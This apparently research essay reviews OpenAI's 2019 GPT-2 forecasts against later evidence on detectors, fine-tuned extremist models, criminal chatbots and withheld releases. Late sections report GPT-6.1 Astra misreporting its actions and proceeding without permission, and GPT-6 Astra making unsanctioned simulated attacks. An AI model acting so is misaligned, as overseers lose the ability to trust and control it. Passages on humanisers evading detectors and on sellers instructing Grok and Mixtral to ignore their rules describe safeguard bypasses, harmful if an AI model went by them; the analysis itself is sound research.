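Commercial detectors have improved a great deal since 2023, especially at not flagging human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, a rate of 0.01%. For human texts, that meets the strictest standard OpenAI set in 2019. Smaller tests provide weaker evidence. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports no false positives for Pangram or its competitor GPTZero in 200 human texts, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

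Failing to spot machine-written text is the larger problem. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT (*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, 2026). Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues also used abstracts, then ran the machine versions through a commercial "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026). Russell and colleagues instead told o1-pro to disguise its own articles.

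| Test | Who or what judged | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed | Missed after humanising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Vote of five practised readers | 0% | 0–3% | 0% |
| Russell and colleagues | Pangram | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| Russell and colleagues | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0–23% | 53% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram | 0% | 19% | 98.5% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | GPTZero | 0% | 44% | 96% |
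| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram | 0.02% | 6.5–80%, depending on the model | Not tested |

In Russell and colleagues' test, both commercial detectors caught all 30 articles that had been through ordinary paraphrasing. Binoculars, a free detector, caught only 13% of them at its strictest setting. The specialised humaniser was much better at evading detection than ordinary paraphrasing, although Karr and colleagues did not check whether its output still made scientific sense.

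Nakajima and Mizuno also tested OpenAI's 2019 detector. When they set it to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, it flagged a median of 0.1% of machine-written ones, so it was, if anything, more likely to flag a human-written abstract.

Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors, which caught nearly all the text from the model they were trained on but could miss nearly all the text from another. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, and detectors trained on the GPT-5.6 models did no better on GPT-4's. The failures were associated with differences in vocabulary. A model's age alone does not explain them, because if newer text were simply more human, detectors trained on newer models should have caught older text easily. Combining 23 detectors, one for each model, caught almost everything but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts.

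Pangram, too, showed no significant tendency to miss more text from later models. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 80% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, about 98% of Pangram's flags would be correct if the 1,000 machine posts came from GPT-5. If they came from Muse-Glimmer, about 91% of Pangram's flags would still be correct, but it would miss about 800 of the machine posts.

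Forecast 5 is partly borne out. OpenAI expected larger models to make detection harder, but detectors have since become good enough that a flag on an entire text is strong evidence that a model wrote it. The steady decline in detection that OpenAI predicted has not appeared, at least if a model's release date is a fair stand-in for its size, which developers often keep secret. Solaiman and colleagues also expected "a cat and mouse game" between writers and detectors, and people who make an effort to evade detection still usually succeed.

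### Schools and metadata

Solaiman and colleagues suggested that platforms might have to track metadata more carefully to detect the use of language models, and gave education as an example. One signal they mentioned was how long someone takes to write a given amount of text.

Many schools and universities first tried to detect AI writing from the text itself. Turnitin, whose software checks student work for plagiarism, added an AI detector in April 2023. Vanderbilt University switched it off that August. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before. At Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1%, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

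Today's detectors would make fewer such mistakes, but they can't establish what a student did. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of existing abstracts, a use of AI that some institutions would allow. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and GPTZero 38%, while almost all the humanised ones passed. A student who openly uses AI to polish an essay may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write it and then disguises the result. False positives also depend on which labels an institution counts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few on essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counted, but about ten times as many for GPTZero when "mixed" and less confident labels counted too.

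Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation of the work. A revision history records how a text grew, which is close to what Solaiman and colleagues suggested. Their suggestion was sound, but seven years later researchers were still having to urge institutions to adopt it. Some academic gatekeepers have instead moved towards judging the text itself. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran every submission to its position paper track through Pangram and, as Nakajima and Mizuno report, rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review.

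## Fine-tuned models, copies and the value of the delay

### The Middlebury study

Forecast 6 was that fine-tuning would give extremists consistent propaganda and make detectors less reliable. It rests mainly on a study by Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute, which Solaiman and colleagues printed as an appendix. The Middlebury team worried more about commentary than about fake news. Extremists try to swamp discussions on forums and under popular videos, and a comment written for that purpose only has to roughly fit the conversation and express their ideology.

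The team collected four sets of texts: manifestos by white-supremacist attackers, translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writing, and Marxist-Leninist works by Lenin, Mao and others. It fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set. Each copy then generated about 50 passages on the greatest danger facing the world, and several dozen more without a prompt.

Because ideology is hard to measure directly, the team compared the vocabulary of the four models' output. It listed the words that most distinguished each model's output and used a program to sort the passages into topics. The models mostly separated along ideological lines, and the team concluded that GPT-2 learned the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly.

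Vocabulary is a weak stand-in for belief, because people attacking a belief use much the same words as people defending it. The white-supremacist model confused the two. One of the manifestos sets out arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them, and the model's output called for Christianity's destruction for several lines before it returned to attacking Islam. One sample from the anarchist model reads like a think-tank report on income inequality. In one of the sorting tests, a topic consisted largely of all-purpose words such as "say", "time" and "make", and the team admitted that right-wing extremism did not stand out. Nobody had yet tested the passages on readers, although the team planned to. The study is decent evidence that GPT-2 could imitate a movement's language, but it doesn't indicate whether the imitation would persuade anyone.

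### When a few flags justify suspicion

The detector Grover did badly on this fine-tuned text, but the team tested only a small sample, and Grover had not been trained on any of these models' output. Grover can still detect some fine-tuned text. Solaiman and colleagues cite another group that fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write product reviews, on which Grover was 97% accurate.

The Middlebury team still thought that flags on one or two percent of a network's posts would justify suspicion, since Grover almost never flagged human text. Whether that is right depends on the false positive rate, f. If the detector's mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that n human-written posts attract at least two flags is

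1 − (1 − f)ⁿ − nf(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

For an account with 100 posts, two flags are 2%.

| False positive rate | Chance that 100 human-written posts get two or more flags |
|---|---|
| 2% | 60% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% |

So the argument works only if the false positive rate is far below the share of posts flagged. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a platform that checked 10,000 innocent accounts of this size would suspect about 46 of them. Mistakes may also cluster, since a detector that misjudges one post by a formulaic writer will probably misjudge other posts by the same writer.

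To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of human texts, one would have to test it on roughly 3,000 of them without a single false flag. Grover's record was far too short for that. Pangram's record of two false flags in 20,100 web pages would be sufficient, at least for similar kinds of writing.

### Real fine-tunes and relabelled chatbots

The closest later match to the Middlebury scenario was partly a prank. Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about AI research, took GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 134.5 million posts (Mellor, 2022) from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a forum full of racism and conspiracy theories. He called the result GPT-4chan and deployed it on the same board, where its bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, according to The Gradient (2022). The style was convincing enough to confuse users at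 first, but they soon concluded from the frequency of the posts that they were dealing with a bot. Kilcher said they had also wondered why somebody from the Seychelles was posting in every thread.

Kilcher also published the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. People downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face disabled access, and several of them posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher challenged critics to name a concrete harm that existing models could not also cause. The Gradient answered that a ready-made hate-speech model saves the next person most of the work. That seems right, but its article came out within weeks of the release, too early to know what the downloaders would do with the model.

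Products sold to criminals are harder to classify because the sellers exaggerate. WormGPT went on sale in 2023 as a chatbot without ChatGPT's restrictions. Its creator told Krebs on Security (2023) that it ran on GPT-J, had about 200 paying customers and was no different from any other uncensored AI. But Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that he claimed to have fine-tuned it. After bad publicity, he began blocking subjects such as ransomware.

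Later sellers reused the name WormGPT. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* (2025) describes two such products examined by the security company Cato Networks. One was xAI's hosted model Grok, and the other was Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. The sellers had added instructions telling each model to ignore its rules. Google (2026) investigated Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a custom AI running on private machines, and found that it ran on commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. *Malla* (2024), an academic study of underground AI services, found that they were built on uncensored models and on public models whose restrictions the sellers had bypassed.

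| Case | Underlying model | What the maker changed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury study, 2019 | GPT-2 | Fine-tuned it | The team's own experiment |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | GPT-J | Fine-tuned it | Kilcher published the model |
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J | Fine-tuned it, he said | The creator's word |
| Later "WormGPT" products | Grok and Mixtral | Added instructions | Cato Networks, in The Record |
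| Xanthorox | Gemini and other commercial models | Built a toolkit around them | Google |

Extremists seem to have done even less fine-tuning. Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, judged that a full "terrorist GPT" for recruitment needed more computing power and skill than most terrorists had. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, followed the Islamic State's supporters online and found them using ordinary AI tools to translate and to make images and news bulletins. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. Its advice on chatbots included asking them for halal business ideas. By April 2026 some supporters were discussing open-weight models they could run privately on their own machines. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that any of this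 had enlarged the group's audience or brought in recruits.

The more serious cases involve people asking for practical help, which the Middlebury team did not study. The Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes an Islamic State supporter who allegedly put technical questions about explosives to an uncensored model. Tech Against Terrorism's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) counts more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an operational assistant. It is unclear how many of those attacks would have happened without AI. Tech Against Terrorism also put almost 2,500 requests based on terrorist uses to 27 models. About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

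Criminals still seem to be ahead of extremists in using AI to cause harm. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, attributes the most sophisticated and scalable harms to criminals. Blazakis, one of the Middlebury authors, was still writing mainly about possibilities in 2026. *Terrorist financing in the age of large language models* (Blazakis, 2026) examines how terrorists could use models to raise money.

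Forecast 6 was partly correct. Kilcher showed that fine-tuning for misuse works, and detectors can still fail badly on models they were not trained on. But most of the documented misusers did not fine-tune a model. A general chatbot with suitable instructions was easier to obtain and usually more capable than anything they could have trained themselves.

### Copies of GPT-2 and what came after

Part of forecast 7 had already happened when OpenAI published it. During 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and announced that he would publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their 1.5-billion-parameter copy in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original, partly to show that it could be done. It took roughly $50,000 worth of cloud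 computing.

Leahy, who had held back a smaller model, later co-founded EleutherAI, the volunteer group that published GPT-J in 2021. GPT-4chan was built on GPT-J, and apparently so was the first WormGPT.

Copying GPT-2 has since become quick and cheap enough for one person to do. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same size in 24 hours on eight rented chips, for $672. In early 2026 he matched GPT-2's score on a collection of standard tests in about three hours, for $73. He estimated that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000, which means the price had fallen almost 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

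Models moved onto personal devices as well. The version of GPT-2 that ran on iPhones in 2019 had 124 million parameters. In 2024 Apple announced a model that would run on the phone itself, with about 3 billion parameters, twice as many as the full GPT-2. Many larger open-weight models run on a laptop, and Broekaert and Clarke note that even non-technical people can increasingly customise them.

Forecast 7 is borne out. It set no deadline, but the changes were large, and most had arrived within about five years.

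The forecast applies less to the strongest models, which are far harder to copy than GPT-2 was. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but at 2.8 trillion parameters the model is too big to run on a home computer. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a test by British and American government institutes in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Open-weight models in late 2026 are generally some months behind the best hosted ones. Withholding a model can therefore give defenders a head start, but probably not a long one.

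### Did the delay achieve anything?

OpenAI's critics disagreed about what was wrong with the delay. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some called it a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning professor at Caltech, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making the research harder to reproduce. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was of little use for work that others could easily replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

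OpenAI defended the pauses by saying they gave researchers time to study the risks and the public time to become more suspicious of what it read. Jack Clark told the US Congress in June 2019 that staged release was a prototype for responsible norms.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built Grover, argued that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself. If so, withholding GPT-2 would have made its output harder to detect. OpenAI's experiments partly undercut this argument, because RoBERTa, which OpenAI used for its November detector, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of the same size did. Researchers still needed samples of that output to train a detector, but OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes in May without releasing the larger models.

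The lack of visible misuse does little to settle the argument. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio

P(little misuse | the delay prevented it) / P(little misuse | there was little to prevent)

Both probabilities are high, so the ratio is close to 1 and neither side has much reason to change its mind. The period after the delay is more informative. Anyone could download Gokaslan and Cohen's copy from August 2019 and the original from November. No developer could monitor or ban the users. If the delay had been holding back people ready to misuse the model, some should have appeared then. The Gradient and The Decoder both report that the feared harms never happened.

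The delay may have prevented harm by giving others nine months to prepare. Solaiman and colleagues mention talks with companies that disinformation campaigns might target, but they don't describe any defence that those companies built as a result. OpenAI's announcement may also have attracted people interested in misusing GPT-2, since OpenAI itself attributed early talk of misuse on forums to the publicity.

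The case that the delay built habits is somewhat stronger. Leahy had a finished model and an announced plan, and other researchers talked him out of it. Salesforce used a trial review process from the Partnership on AI, an industry body working with OpenAI on publication norms, when it decided to publish its CTRL language model. In 2022 The Gradient cited GPT-2 as a precedent that Kilcher should have known about. But Kilcher released GPT-4chan despite that precedent, and Hugging Face, which had no tool ready for restricting access to a model, had to rush one out in response.

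On this evidence, the delay probably prevented little or no misuse of GPT-2. It also did fairly little harm, since outside researchers had smaller versions to work on during the nine months they waited for the largest. Publicity may have been part of the motive, but that doesn't affect whether the delay worked.

### Later decisions to hold back a model

Forecast 8 was that staged release combined with research partnerships would become standard practice. Releasing a family of models from smallest to largest, with pauses to look for harm, did not become common. Developers instead tested a model, added safeguards and then released it, as The Decoder describes.

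In April 2026 Anthropic returned to withholding, offering Claude Mythos Preview only for defensive security work to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic had much firmer evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. On a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, it wrote 181 working attacks, while the previous model wrote two in several hundred attempts. Simon Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he thought the caution was probably justified this time.

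Anthropic's partners also had the definite job of using the extra time to find and repair flaws before attackers could use them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. But the people who maintain open-source software were already busy. The Decoder reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on AI-generated reports of flaws. Extra time does little good if defenders cannot keep up with the flaws they find.

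Anthropic planned to make models of this class broadly available later, with safeguards. It would first introduce and refine those safeguards in a new Claude Opus model, which posed less risk. Security professionals whose work the restrictions affected could apply to a Cyber Verification Program. Like staged release, the plan involved learning from a less risky model before releasing a riskier one. But OpenAI let anyone download each model as it came out in 2019, while Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview and can still change who has access because it hosts the model.

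OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason: the model's own conduct was a danger even when its user meant no harm. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

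Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected people to dismiss the cancellation as an attempt to excite investors, much as they had dismissed the GPT-2 delay. Jackson replied that investors seemed to be reacting badly to safety worries, and objected more to OpenAI deciding alone. A rival may choose differently, so Jackson wants governments to assess models before release. Leahy's restraint failed in this way when Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy of GPT-2.

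Governments have begun to take part in reviewing models. In 2019 OpenAI's outside partners were four academic groups it had chosen. By 2026, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with the major AI laboratories that apply before a model's release and cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An executive order that June required American agencies to adopt a framework for reviewing models before release, but the framework is voluntary, which falls short of what Jackson wants. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models that are already public. In September, as Jackson notes, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

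Forecast 8 was partly correct. Developers still work with outsiders before releasing a model, now including a government body, but staged release as OpenAI originally meant it has largely disappeared. No public record shows that Anthropic or OpenAI based its 2026 decisions on GPT-2. Clark handled policy at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, but that does not show that the GPT-2 decision led to the later ones.
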